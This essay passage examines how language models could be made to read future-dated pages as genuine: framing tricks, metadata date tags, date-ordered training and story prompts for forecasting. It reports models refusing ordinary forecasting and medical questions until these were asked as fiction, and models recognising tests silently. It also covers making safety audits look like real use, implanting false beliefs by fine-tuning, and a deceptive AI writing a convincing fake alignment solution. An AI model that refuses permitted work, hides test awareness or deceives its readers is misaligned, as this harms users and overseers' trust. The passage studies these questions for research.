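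The model might then start predicting AI output. In a small example from Hubinger and colleagues, an earlier GPT-3.5 model wrote a bland essay on the future of AI and ended it with "This article was written by an AI writer." When they asked for the author at the start of the essay instead, the model named someone called Sophia. The model's own prose seems to have changed its estimate of who was writing, although its assistant training may also have inclined it to mention AI.

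The other proposal is to leave out whatever is hard to fake. Hubinger and colleagues mention a full camera frame from the future, which nobody could produce today without mistakes. If the prompt omits the frame, the model has to average over everything the frame might have shown, so the user can't get its contents wrong. But if a page from 2035 is rich in detail except where the details would be hard to forge, the pattern of omissions may itself be evidence that the page is a prompt.

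Hubinger and colleagues doubt that either method will hide the prompt from a capable model, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. Their example is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can multiply two candidate factors in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published the right ones. If a page dated 2035 quotes false factors, one multiplication is enough to expose it. The user can leave out RSA-2048, but it is much harder to be sure that nothing else on the page is easier to check than to produce, such as a table of experimental results that has to agree with physics the user doesn't know.

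If this is right, the tricks should work best on weak models, which can't check much, and worst on the strong models whose answers about 2035 would be useful.

### Filtering against current models

Safety testing has a modern version of the filter. Developers use automated audits, in which one AI model invents a situation and simulates its surroundings to see whether another model misbehaves. The audit is less informative if the tested model can tell the situation is fake. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used a copy of the tested model as the discriminator. This meets the requirement that the discriminator be as capable as the model it protects against. At every step, the auditor wrote four candidate actions and revised each one twice after criticism from the copy. The copy then compared the results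 in pairs and picked the one that looked most like real use.

Afterwards, another copy of the model compared a finished audit with a transcript of real use and picked the more realistic one. If audits were indistinguishable from real use, it would pick the audit half the time.

| Tested model | Audits judged more realistic, before | After filtering and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
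| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The method helps on every model but doesn't reach 50% on any of them. Most of the gain came from the revisions. In a separate comparison on Sonnet 4.6, generating up to eight candidates and keeping the best barely improved realism. That procedure is the closest to what Hubinger and colleagues describe.

The audits also drifted from their purpose as they became more realistic, most of all with GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues expected this, since the situations they wanted to test are rarely the ones that look most ordinary. A page from 2035 would probably have the same problem, because the most believable version has the least information about what is new in 2035.

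Results from an earlier variant of the method suggest that stronger models are harder to fool. Before any filtering, Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of three Claude models, judged the audit more realistic than the real transcript 66% of the time, compared with 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7. Filtering and revision raised these figures to 83%, 35% and 11%. Opus 4.7's score for openly voicing suspicion fell from 19% to under 1%, but it still picked out the real transcript in about nine out of ten comparisons, so a model may be able to tell that a prompt is fake without saying so.

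These were conversations and coding sessions with no future dates in them, and a model asked to compare two transcripts may notice more than it would unprompted. Some of the gap may also come from the subject matter. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that a high-stakes task can make a model suspicious however realistic the setting, because models probably don't yet do such work. A complete solution to AI alignment would be suspicious for the same reason, whatever the website or date.

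### Convincing a model of something false

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied these framing tricks to future-dated documents. The closest experiments tested whether assistant models could be convinced of false facts, some about events after the training cutoff.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had Claude write 20 "maximally convincing" system prompts for each false fact and kept the most effective one. (A system prompt is the text a developer places before the conversation.) The 24 facts ranged from plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025, to an inverse cube law of gravity. The tested model, Llama 3.3 70B, readily applied most of the facts in practical tasks and in rough estimates several steps removed from the fact, though it did worse on the egregiously false ones.

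Prompts that Claude wrote to be persuasive worked better than pasting in a long description of a world where the fact was true. This is some support for the view that a better prompt helps.

When Slocum and colleagues told the model to answer from common sense and first principles, or had a second model argue against the fact over four turns, the model often gave up the fact. A model plainly instructed to *pretend* that a fact was true behaved similarly, going along until someone asked it to examine its reasoning. This may not matter to a user who only wants the consequences of an assumption worked out, but it is a bad sign for someone who wants the model to treat a page from 2035 as a real record.

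In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, inside a tag marked "facts". When the model went along with a false fact, it almost always cited the prompt as its source. They also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words, and counted how many of the top ten words at each layer meant something like "false" or "mistaken". The count averaged 0.534 just after the model read a false fact and 0.007 just after it read a true one. After two rebuttals, the model still held to the false fact in 0.6% of conversations.

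Fine-tuning on thousands of such facts changed this considerably, but least for facts dated after the cutoff. Sutradhar and Roger think this is because the model has no other information about those events, so it attributes them to the text in front of it. A page from 2035 consists largely of facts from after the cutoff. Presenting a fact as a news article or a policy document made the fine-tuned model more likely to cite the prompt, and the share of answers that used the fact as the model's own knowledge fell from 77% to about 40%. A further round of training mostly removed the difference.

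Both experiments used assistant models, and a tag marked "facts" makes it clear that somebody supplied the contents. A base model reading a seamless imitation of a web page might behave differently, but nobody seems to have shown that it does.

An anecdote also supports giving the model an independent source of evidence. *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, in The Hans India, reports that Google's Gemini 3 disputed the current date with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy until it could search the live web, and then apologised. But live search is not always enough. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, by jefftk, shows Gemini dismissing real search results as "almost certainly simulated".

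## The case that training has to make dates trustworthy

A user can surround a page dated 2035 with news reports and endorsements, but the user typed those too, and a novelist could have written the same text. People who hold the third view conclude that the remedy has to come in training. The model has to learn that one particular kind of date is reliable and that it may be given documents later than any it has seen. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a model which has never seen future data would predict the future without such training, but they think it "quite likely" that developers can provide it. They propose labeling every training document with its true date and address, or training on documents in date order.

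### Tags that authors can't write

*Metadata* is information about a document, such as its date and web address. Ordinary training text contains some metadata, but authors control it and can, for example, open a story with a date in 2035. Under the proposal, developers add the metadata themselves, inside a tag that begins with a reserved marker never found in ordinary text. A novel published in 2019 and set in 2035 would then have 2035 in its text and 2019 in its tag.

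The model could learn which date to trust from such mismatches. Across millions of documents, authors sometimes invent or mistype the dates in the text, while the dates in the tags match the time of writing. A story tagged 2012 won't mention a device that came out in 2016, even if it is set in 2040. The model therefore predicts the text better if it relies on the tag.

Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested placing the tag at a random point in each document, with the date and address in random order. When the tag comes first, the model learns to predict text from a date and an address. When it comes later, the model predicts the tag from the text before it, so it also learns to date documents and guess where they appeared.

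After training, a user can go from tag to page or from page to tag. To get a post from 2050, they write a tag with a date in March 2050 and the Alignment Forum's address, and let the model continue. To find out how the model reads an existing page, they paste in the page, open a tag and look at the probability the model gives to each possible date. If the page is headed 14 March 2035, the probability on 2035 is the model's probability that the page is genuine, and the probability on dates before the training cutoff is its probability that the page is fiction or misdated. The predicted address helps to separate fiction from misdated pages, since a fiction magazine suggests a story, a research site suggests a typing error, and a research site with a date of 1 April suggests a joke. The model's ordinary output shows all this less directly.

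A similar idea came up earlier in a forum discussion about whether GPT-style models could help with research. One commenter worried that a model trained on human text could only imitate a human pretending to be something more capable. Another replied that developers could label every scientific publication with a special token, its date and its number of citations. Users would then prompt the model with that token, a future date and a high citation count. The commenter argued that nearly everything written so far about publications in 2040 is science fiction, so the model needs true labels to distinguish stories about the future from papers written in it. Predicting a 2040 paper in *Nature* would then require little more than assuming that *Nature* will still be a serious journal.

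Giving the paper a high citation count is a clever way to ask for good research, but it makes the prompt slightly harder to believe. Papers take years to collect citations, so a paper from 2040 could only appear in the training data as highly cited some years after 2040.

### How much a reliable tag is worth

The earlier calculation for a sober page dated 14 March 2035 gave weights of 900 to fiction, 90 to misdated and 10 to genuine. Suppose the user adds a tag with the same date. A genuine page from that day would have this tag, but a page from before the cutoff would have it only if the developers had made a mistake. The weights for fiction and misdated therefore shrink in proportion to the error rate.

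| Pre-cutoff pages of this kind with a wrong tag | Fiction | Misdated | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 83% | 8% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 1% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 99% |

Realistic style and references to later events together raised the probability that the text is genuine to 24%. A tag with one error in a thousand raises it to 91%, because the tag is evidence against both fiction and misdated pages, and no novelist can produce it.

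The relevant error rate is the one among pages that mention 2035, which could be much higher than the average. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, trained models on dated news articles and took the dates from the articles' web addresses or page code. A process like this could copy a mistyped 2035 from the page into the date tag. Developers could prevent that by rejecting any date later than the day they downloaded the page.

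Hubinger and colleagues want developers to go further and commit in advance to making all training metadata as genuine as they can, and to make this commitment as easy as possible for the model to infer. Otherwise the model might treat a future date as one that somebody mislabeled on purpose. If some doubt remains, the user can add further observations, as with the framing tricks.

Hubinger and colleagues think false tags should be safe in prompts as long as none appear in training. The user's tag is false because nobody has published a page on 14 March 2035. Ideally, the model has learned to predict only what the developers' collection process would record. Users' prompts are not part of that process, so the model has no experience of tags that users made up.

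However, the model might have learned something broader, such as predicting any text that resembles its training data. That would include prompts with made-up tags, so the model would have good reason to treat a tag from 2035 as unreliable. Its training data may also include examples of prompts with invented metadata, since some people will post their prompts online. Developers who collect those posts would have to give each one a true tag and convert the invented tag inside it to ordinary text.

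### Dates past the end of the data

The table applies only if the genuine reading starts with a weight above 0. For a model with a strict end date, that weight is 0, so a tag can't raise it, however rare the errors are. With no errors at all, every weight is 0 and Bayes' rule gives no answer.

Date tags could even make this problem worse. A model trained without them has to estimate when each document was written, so it can only roughly estimate where its data ends. Tags supply an enormous number of reliable dates, none later than the January 2026 cutoff. The model could learn both that tags are always right and that they never go past the cutoff. A tag from 2035 breaks one of these rules, and the training data doesn't show which one the model should drop.

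Training in date order addresses this more directly. At every point, the model has seen only older documents and has to predict newer ones, like the model in the vault that sees its camera frames in sequence. Developers normally shuffle their data instead, so the model sees pages from 2025 near the start of training, and the pages it sees later are never really from its future.

This reverses the earlier result, where a model lost almost nothing by giving the genuine reading a probability of only 1%. If that reading is right and the alternatives give almost no probability to the text that follows, the same model has about 6.6 bits of extra loss per document. Training would then push the model strongly towards treating later dates as genuine.

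The main objection, which Hubinger and colleagues raise themselves, is that the model gets little practice at predicting far ahead. If the documents arrive in a continuous sequence, it only practices predicting a very short time ahead. To practice predicting ten years ahead, it has to skip ten years, and twenty years of data leave room for only one or two such jumps. It isn't clear that either many short gaps or one or two long ones would prepare the model for a post from 2050.

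Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model that robustly predicts a minute ahead could probably predict further ahead by repeating the step. But getting from January 2026 to March 2035 takes more than 3,300 steps, even at one day each. The model would have to use its own predictions as the record of each day, so mistakes would accumulate, and a strong model might detect that the text was AI-written.

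It is also unclear whether date order alone teaches a model to look ahead. After each batch, training adjusts the model to make that batch's documents more probable. It can do this by teaching the model the new facts, which is probably easier than making it better at anticipating the next ones. Researchers can check long-range predictions without waiting decades by using vintage models, which are trained only on text from before a historical date.

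Training in date order also has a practical drawback, because models tend to forget old material while they train on new material. Dhingra and colleagues found this when they updated models on news from 2019 alone. A model trained with year labels lost very little of what it knew about 2010 to 2018, even when 60% of the update data came from 2019, while the same model without labels got worse on the older years. Year labels and date order may therefore work better together than separately.

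### Models trained with dates

The experiments so far are much smaller than these proposals. Dhingra and colleagues put a prefix such as "year: 2014" before sentences from news articles published from 2010 to 2018, and trained a model to fill in missing names and dates. They tested it on articles from 2019 and 2020. The model trained with year prefixes had a *perplexity* of 13.6, compared with 14.4 for the one trained without them. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

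None of the models predicted the facts that changed after 2018, and the prefix only helped the model carry unchanged facts forward. Still, the model responded sensibly to years it had never seen. As the year in the prefix moved from 2019 towards 2029, the model became less confident in its 2018 answers, especially for facts that had already changed during the previous decade. In a separate set of 86 questions about the future, the prefix helped the model judge which facts were likely to change, but only for the first few years after training. This suggests that a trained date label can keep some of its meaning past the end of the data. But the result is weaker evidence about whole documents, because filling a blank in a single sentence gives a model little opportunity to write fiction.

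Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*, trained models directly to predict future text. They trained on abstracts of language-processing papers from 2003 to 2019, tuned their method on those from 2020 and tested it on those from 2021. One part of the system tracked each word's use over the preceding years and raised or lowered its probability for the following year. The best version also used the abstract written so far, to avoid inserting fashionable terms where they didn't fit.

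On the 2021 abstracts, this version reached a perplexity of 19.8, compared with 21.1 for the best ordinary model, which was trained on only the three most recent years. Human raters judged that half of its abstracts described a method that was new or matched recent research, compared with a quarter for a model trained on all the years without dates. But Li and Flanigan use "new" to mean closer to the abstracts of 2020 and 2021, and they accept that the system can't come up with entirely new topics or methods. One of its sample abstracts proposes a clustering algorithm that uses word embeddings, which would have looked dated by 2021.

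This is real forward prediction, and it worked because the system received the earlier years as input and had to produce the next one. But it predicted only one year at a time and mostly followed trends in vocabulary. A reader in 2019 could have learned from it which terms were becoming popular, but not what anyone was about to discover.

The most recent example is TLM-1, a model that learns to predict text from dates and dates from text. In *A Model of the Language Process*, Duderstadt and Helm (2026) took an existing model that fills in blanks and trained it further on about 750 million words of American English. They added 30 tokens, one for each year from 1990 to 2019, and put the correct one before each passage. They hid the year 90% of the time, so the model had to predict it from the text. It picked the exact year 70% of the time, compared with about 3% for random guessing. The same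 ability would let a user open a metadata tag and read the model's guess of the date.

Going from the year to the text was harder. Duderstadt and Helm gave TLM-1 the sentence "President ___ made a speech today" and changed the year token. Read directly, the model's top answer was Obama in every year, including the 1990s. They put this down to an imbalance in the training text, or to the original model, which had learned its habits without any dates. Bayes' rule shows how such a habit can overwhelm a date:

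$$P(\text{name} \mid \text{sentence}, \text{year}) = \frac{P(\text{year} \mid \text{sentence}, \text{name})}{P(\text{year} \mid \text{sentence})} \times P(\text{name} \mid \text{sentence})$$

The last factor is the starting probability the model gives each name, ignoring the year. As an illustration, suppose the model rates 1995 as twenty times as likely in a sentence about Clinton as in one about Obama, but Obama's starting probability is a hundred times Clinton's. The model then favors Obama by five to one. When Duderstadt and Helm instead gave the model's four most likely answers equal starting probabilities, the names followed the presidents' actual terms.

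TLM-1 had therefore learned which names belong to which years, but its direct answers didn't show it. A model that gets date tags late in training could have the same problem and might keep writing science fiction under future dates, as TLM-1 kept writing Obama. Adding date tags from the start of pre-training would probably help. The correction is hard to apply to a post from 2050, because it needs a short list of possible answers, and nobody can list the possible posts.

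TLM-1 also has no token for any year outside 1990 to 2019, so a user can't ask it about 2035. The tokens it learned lie along a curve in date order, and someone could try to extend the curve to add a token for 2020, but nothing in TLM-1's training indicates what that token should mean. Users can at least ask about later years if the date is written in ordinary digits, as in Dhingra and colleagues' prefix.

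### Training on events that never happened

Developers can also train a model to believe that a made-up event happened. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which researchers developed into a general technique in 2025, one model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and papers that treat the event as fact. The developers then train another model on these documents as if they were ordinary web text. If this method can make a model believe in a false event, it might also make a model accept a future date.

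Slocum and colleagues applied the technique to the same 24 false facts and Llama model as in their prompting experiment. For each fact, they described a world in which it was true, had an AI write 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each from that description, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Beliefs usually began to form after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

Most of the facts held up much better after fine-tuning than they had with a prompt. When Slocum and colleagues told the fine-tuned models that some of their training had been false and asked them to answer from first principles, the models usually still gave the answers they had been trained to give. They also defended those answers in debates with another model. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F could reason for nearly a thousand tokens, mention the usual advice, and still answer 450°F.

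Slocum and colleagues also trained *probes*, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. This test used a smaller Llama model with 20 false and 20 true facts.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its BRICS application in January 2025 | The probes couldn't detect any of these |
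| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | The probes missed three out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly withstood challenges, but the probes detected them |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed under scrutiny, and the probes detected them |

The gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to critique a text containing it. False facts tended to take hold much more firmly throughout when the original model assigned them a higher probability.

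The success with events after the cutoff is encouraging for the training view, although the false versions of these events were easy to believe. In many of them, a surprising real event hadn't happened, so even the untrained model leaned towards the false version. The untrained model declined to answer roughly half of the open questions about these events because they came after its cutoff. After fine-tuning, it declined only 20%. So the documents made the model more willing to discuss a period it had treated as unknown.

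One of the features a probe used to detect implanted facts is normally active when a model processes hypothetical scenarios. The model may therefore represent some of these facts partly as suppositions, which would give them something in common with fiction. But the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected this difference in style.

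Slocum and colleagues also varied how credible the documents were. The results were the same whether the documents mentioned real people and institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the beliefs on some tests. None of these changes presented the documents as stories, so we don't know whether a label such as "fiction" would stop a model from coming to believe in a false event. If it didn't, the distinction between fiction and record would matter much less in training than it does in a prompt.

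### A tag that a model learns to believe

Sutradhar and Roger come closest to testing a trained metadata tag, though their tag contains a fact instead of a date. In one example, the fact is that the Juno mission found in December 2026 that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had disappeared. The document after the tag treats the fact as true, as an article mourning the storm would. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict the documents but not the tags, then tested it with new facts in the tag.

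The model treated a new fact as its own knowledge in 9% of answers to simple questions before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. So it had learned to trust the tag in general, even when the contents were new. Measurements of its internal activity supported this, since after training a false fact in the tag no longer brought up words such as "false" or "mistaken" more than a true one did.

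Almost every fact in the tag was false, but the document that followed always agreed with the tag, so the tag was completely reliable within the training data. Sutradhar and Roger also included some true facts so that the tag wouldn't become a sign that the next document was false. This supports the demand for consistent metadata, since a model seems to learn to trust a tag from how well it matches the text that follows.

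The result also shows that trust increased roughly with the logarithm of the number of different facts in training. Developers could train a date tag on genuine documents from any number of past dates, but they have none from the future. Facts dated after the cutoff remained a weak point for the tag, even though they made up about a quarter of the training facts.

Slocum and colleagues had found the opposite, that events after the cutoff were among the easiest to implant. The results probably differ because training on thousands of documents about an event stores it in the model's weights, while a tag leaves the prompt as the model's only source of information about the event.

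### False pasts and unwritten futures

Accepting a false event is a different task from predicting a page from the future. In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers made up an event and described it many times, and the model had to learn it and infer some of its consequences. To predict a page from 2035, the model has to infer nine years of events that nobody has described.

Developers could try to close this gap with synthetic documents. They could have an AI write thousands of Alignment Forum posts, tag them with dates from 2030 to 2050, and train a model on them until it reliably accepted such tags. But every post would contain a present-day AI's idea of the future, and the model would learn to produce more of the same. It would accept the date but still write what it would have written if it had read the prompt as fiction. The developers would also have broken their commitment to genuine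 metadata, so a model that learned about this would have good reason to distrust future tags.

They could instead implant only the claim that the model's training data extends to 2036, without inventing anything about the years in between. This would target the strict end date and leave the model to fill in what happened in 2035. It may not work. Sutradhar and Roger tried using their tag to change whether a model thought it was being tested, and in these first experiments the tag did not clearly work better than the same text in an ordinary system prompt. They don't claim that the model believed such statements about its situation, because it might only have gone along with them. In one set of tests, fine-tuning also failed to change the year that a model treats as the present. A capable model could also check the claim against its memory and find nothing about any year after 2026.

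## The case that a story can still carry a forecast

Framing tricks and date tags both try to stop the model from reading the prompt as fiction. People who hold the fourth view would let the model read it that way. A novelist who wants readers to believe a story set in 2035 has to think about what that year will probably be like, including how old today's politicians will be and what a loaf of bread will cost. These expectations end up in the book even though its characters don't exist. A model that writes such a book well also has to draw on expectations, and a reader could try to recover them.

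### Scenes from the 2022 Academy Awards

The best-known test of this idea is now mostly of historical interest. Between April and June 2023, Pham and Cunningham, two economists at Baylor University, tried to get the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT to predict events of 2022. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the training cutoff for both, so the models had to predict events that the economists could look up.

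For the Academy Awards, the direct prompt listed the nominees and asked which was most likely to win. The story prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony on television as the presenter reads out the same names and announces the winner. Two research assistants each ran every prompt 50 times on each model, for a total of 100 trials per prompt. The table shows how often the answer was the actual winner.

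| Award and winner | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, story | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Actor, Will Smith | 17% | 80% | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actor, Troy Kotsur | 1% | 2% | 25% | 100% |
| Best Supporting Actress, Ariana DeBose | 34% | 73% | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress, Jessica Chastain | 0% | 0% | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture, *Coda* | 0% | 0% | 2% | 18% |

Random guessing would be right 20% of the time for the acting awards and 10% for Best Picture, which had ten nominees. GPT-4's stories did far better on the acting awards. GPT-3.5's stories were also very consistent, but sometimes picked the wrong person. J. K. Simmons won Best Supporting Actor in 83% of them, and Olivia Colman won Best Actress in 69%. The 100 trials measure how consistently a model gives an answer, but there are only five real outcomes to check the forecasts against, one per award.

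Pham and Cunningham also asked for monthly US inflation and unemployment. Both models declined the direct question in all 100 trials. In one story, an unnamed economist gives the figures to a class of undergraduates. GPT-4's inflation figures for this character were mostly wrong, and the range of its answers included the actual rate in only four months. In another story, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell gives a speech in October 2022 reviewing the past year month by month. GPT-4's unemployment figures for Powell followed the real decline, and their range included the true figure every month.

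Powell's inflation figures were less accurate. There were eight months in which the actual rate matched only outliers among GPT-4's answers. The answers were closer to consumers' inflation expectations in the University of Michigan's survey. This fits the idea that a story contains the expectations of its time, but inflation in 2022 turned out higher than expected, so the story was wrong in much the same way as consumers were.

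Adding a true fact about 2022 made the forecasts worse. When the prompt mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the embargo on Russian oil and gas, the Powell in GPT-4's stories gave lower inflation figures, even though the embargo should have raised prices. The unemployment figures also became less accurate.

A July 2024 revision has a new title, *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?* "Base" means ChatGPT as OpenAI supplies it. Both models were assistants, and the prompts openly asked them for fiction. The experiment therefore tests whether a story can contain a forecast, but it doesn't show how a base model would read a page dated 2035.

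### Refusals and leaks

The simplest explanation for the higher accuracy in stories is that the story got the model to answer at all. When asked directly about Best Actor, GPT-3.5 gave no prediction in 28 trials, several names in 55, and only Will Smith in the other 17. It was right every time it gave one name, compared with 80% of the time in stories. GPT-4 gave one name in 26 trials and chose Smith in 19 of them (73%), compared with 97% in stories. For Best Actress, it correctly chose Jessica Chastain in 13 of the about 60 trials in which it made a pick (22%), compared with 42% in stories. Refusals therefore explain much of the gap for Smith but less of it for Chastain.

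Pham and Cunningham suspect that OpenAI had made ChatGPT reluctant to predict, since its usage policies restricted uses such as tailored medical and financial advice. They show the same pattern with a medical question. ChatGPT-4 declined to suggest what might be causing a headache and blood in the urine. Asked for a scene from a Tennessee Williams play, it wrote a doctor who suggested an infection, kidney stones or possibly cancer. A base model has not been trained to decline such questions, so asking for a story would not help in this way.

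The second explanation is that the models had already seen some of the results. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call training cutoffs "more of a guideline than a guarantee". Developers publish them to warn users about outdated answers, and the date may cover only pre-training. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra's pre-training data ends in September 2025 but its later training data runs to May 2026. A footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4's pre-training and later training both included "a small amount" of data from after September 2021.

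The 2022 ceremony could easily have been in that small amount, because Will Smith slapped the comedian Chris Rock on stage shortly before winning. Pham and Cunningham checked for leaks by asking about winning lottery numbers, college basketball results and the highest-grossing films of early 2022, and the models failed every time. These failures are good evidence that ChatGPT was not searching the web, but weaker evidence against leaks in the training data, since a few pages from 2022 are much more likely to mention the slap than a lottery draw.

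There is also evidence against a large leak. *Global-Liar* (2024) found that GPT models were markedly less accurate on 300 statements from after September 2021 than on earlier ones. A model that remembered Kotsur's award for *Coda* would probably also remember that the film won Best Picture, but GPT-4 predicted that win in only 18% of its stories.

In May 2024, Pham and Cunningham repeated the test with a version of GPT-4 whose training data ran to December 2023, after the ceremony. It now named Chastain and *Coda* in every story. They conclude that the weaker results of 2023 were real predictions, which is plausible for those two awards. But when they asked the same version directly who was most likely to win Best Picture, it named *Coda* only 2% of the time. A story can therefore bring out a fact that a direct question does not. If the version tested in 2023 had already seen some of the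 outcomes, its stories would have looked better than its direct answers even without skill at forecasting.

Paleka and colleagues give another example of how a prompt can change the knowledge a model shows. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 reported no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the system prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, it correctly dated their meeting to 15 November. The researchers caution that this may have been a good guess, since in October the press was already discussing a visit.

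Running the Oscar test again on a current model wouldn't settle the question, even if the prompt told the model to forget everything after 2021. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested such instructions on forecasting questions. The models kept an advantage on events before their cutoffs, even when their written reasoning appeared to use only what was known by the earlier date.

The third explanation is that telling a story makes the prediction itself better. Pham and Cunningham offer this as speculation. A finding in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* suggests a possible mechanism. Before assistant training, GPT-4's confidence in its answers to a multiple-choice exam closely matched how often it was right, and the later training made this match worse. Writing the presenter's next words is close to the pre-training task, so a story might bring back some of the earlier model's judgment.

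If so, the winners should vary from scene to scene, and a nominee with a 60% chance according to the model should win in about 60 scenes out of 100. The Best Actress scenes fit this pattern, with 42 wins for Chastain and 24 for Kristen Stewart. Kotsur, however, won Supporting Actor in all 100 scenes, even though nobody in September 2021 could have been certain he would win. That result suggests either a leak or a model that turns a mild preference into the same ending every time.

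### Stories against direct forecasts in newer models

Newer models usually answer forecasting questions directly, which makes it fairer to compare direct prompts with story prompts. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave 12 models 334 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after their cutoffs. Each model received the same news summaries with both prompts. The story prompt asked for a film script set the day after the outcome was known, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the event and the probability they had given it.

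Lu scored the answers with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

| Model | Direct | Script |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.1352 | 0.1985 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.1542 | 0.1842 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.1810 | 0.2345 |
| GPT-4o | 0.1883 | 0.1940 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.1798 | 0.2689 |
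| Qwen3-235B | 0.1923 | 0.1871 |

Scripts scored worse for 11 of the 12 models, all except Qwen3-235B. Lu also tested the models on another 130 questions, collecting the news on the day each question opened to prevent leaks. Scripts scored worse on these for 10 of the 12 models.

The two prompts also differed in ways unrelated to fiction. The direct prompt asked for careful step-by-step reasoning and listed forecasting advice, while the script had to be under 150 words. Some of the gap may therefore come from the script leaving less room for reasoning. But o3 reasons before it answers either prompt, and it still scored much worse with the script.

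The scripts also show how storytelling conventions can interfere with a forecast. Lu had to tell the models that the forecasters were never wrong, because otherwise the models sometimes wrote a scene in which the two men admitted a mistake and sighed that such is life. That ending works in a story, but it leaves the user with a forecast that the characters have disowned.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared 37 prompts with a plain question, using four models and 100 questions about December 2024. No prompt significantly improved accuracy. The prompts included a simulated dialogue, a hypothetical scenario and a *premortem*, which usually means imagining that a forecast has failed and explaining why. These are not quite stories about the future, but the results give little reason to expect that such a story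 would help much.

The 2023 advantage therefore probably came mostly from refusals, and perhaps partly from recall. Nobody appears to have run the comparison on a base model, where refusals would not be a factor.

### What makes an event worth writing about

An author chooses events partly because they are likely and partly because they are interesting. If the author gives an outcome $x$ the probability $P_{\text{author}}(x)$, and $s(x)$ is how much more readily that outcome gets into a story, then the share of stories containing it is:

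$$P_{\text{story}}(x) = \frac{P_{\text{author}}(x)\,s(x)}{\sum_{x'} P_{\text{author}}(x')\,s(x')}$$

Suppose someone wants to know how well a city's power grid will work in 2035 and asks a model for a thousand stories about it.

| Outcome | Author's real expectation | Appeal | Share of stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary year | 90% | 1 | 39% |
| A long blackout | 9% | 10 | 39% |
| Total collapse | 1% | 50 | 22% |

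The author's expectations may be sensible, but a reader who counts the stories would put the chance of total collapse at 22% instead of 1%. Asking for more stories would only make the 22% more precise. To correct it, the reader would have to know how appealing each outcome is as a story. They could try to estimate this from old stories set in years that have since passed, but total collapse is so rare that they would have few cases to work from.

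News has a milder form of the same bias. Paleka and colleagues note that it favors events that happened over uninteresting events that, unsurprisingly, didn't happen. Questions written from news reports can therefore reveal their answers. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would think to ask unless it had happened.

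The Academy Awards largely avoid this problem because the prompt fixes the event and the nominees, and the scene works whoever wins, although a writer may slightly prefer an underdog. A request for an Alignment Forum post from 2050 leaves the writer to choose the whole future, so even very accurate Oscar predictions would be weak evidence that such a post is accurate.

A plot also has to be coherent, and details that make it more convincing can make it less likely to come true. If a story makes ten independent claims about 2035, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. A reader can still learn from the individual claims, but the author has probably arranged them around a single idea, and if that idea is wrong, they may all be wrong.

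A model has no data from 2035, but if it reads a document dated that year as genuine, it can use everything it has learned to predict what the year will be like. If it reads the document as fiction, it also has to predict the author's mistakes. It may therefore reproduce a typical novelist's errors about economics, even if it could write about the subject more accurately than most novelists.

### When it is safer not to reach the future

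Hubinger and colleagues write that failing to predict the real future "isn't necessarily a problem", because an accurate prediction of a text from 2050 might reproduce what a harmful AI wants people to read, a danger that Wentworth raised.

Asking for something impressive increases the danger. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a record of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990 the best explanation was two exceptional human players, but by 2022 it was a computer. A complete solution to AI alignment might also be best explained by an AI author. Suppose a model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to people publishing a solution within a year, and a 2 in 1,000 chance to a deceptive AI publishing a convincing fake. Once the prompt states that a convincing solution has appeared, the fake is twice as likely as the real one. The model could then write the fake and still be predicting correctly.

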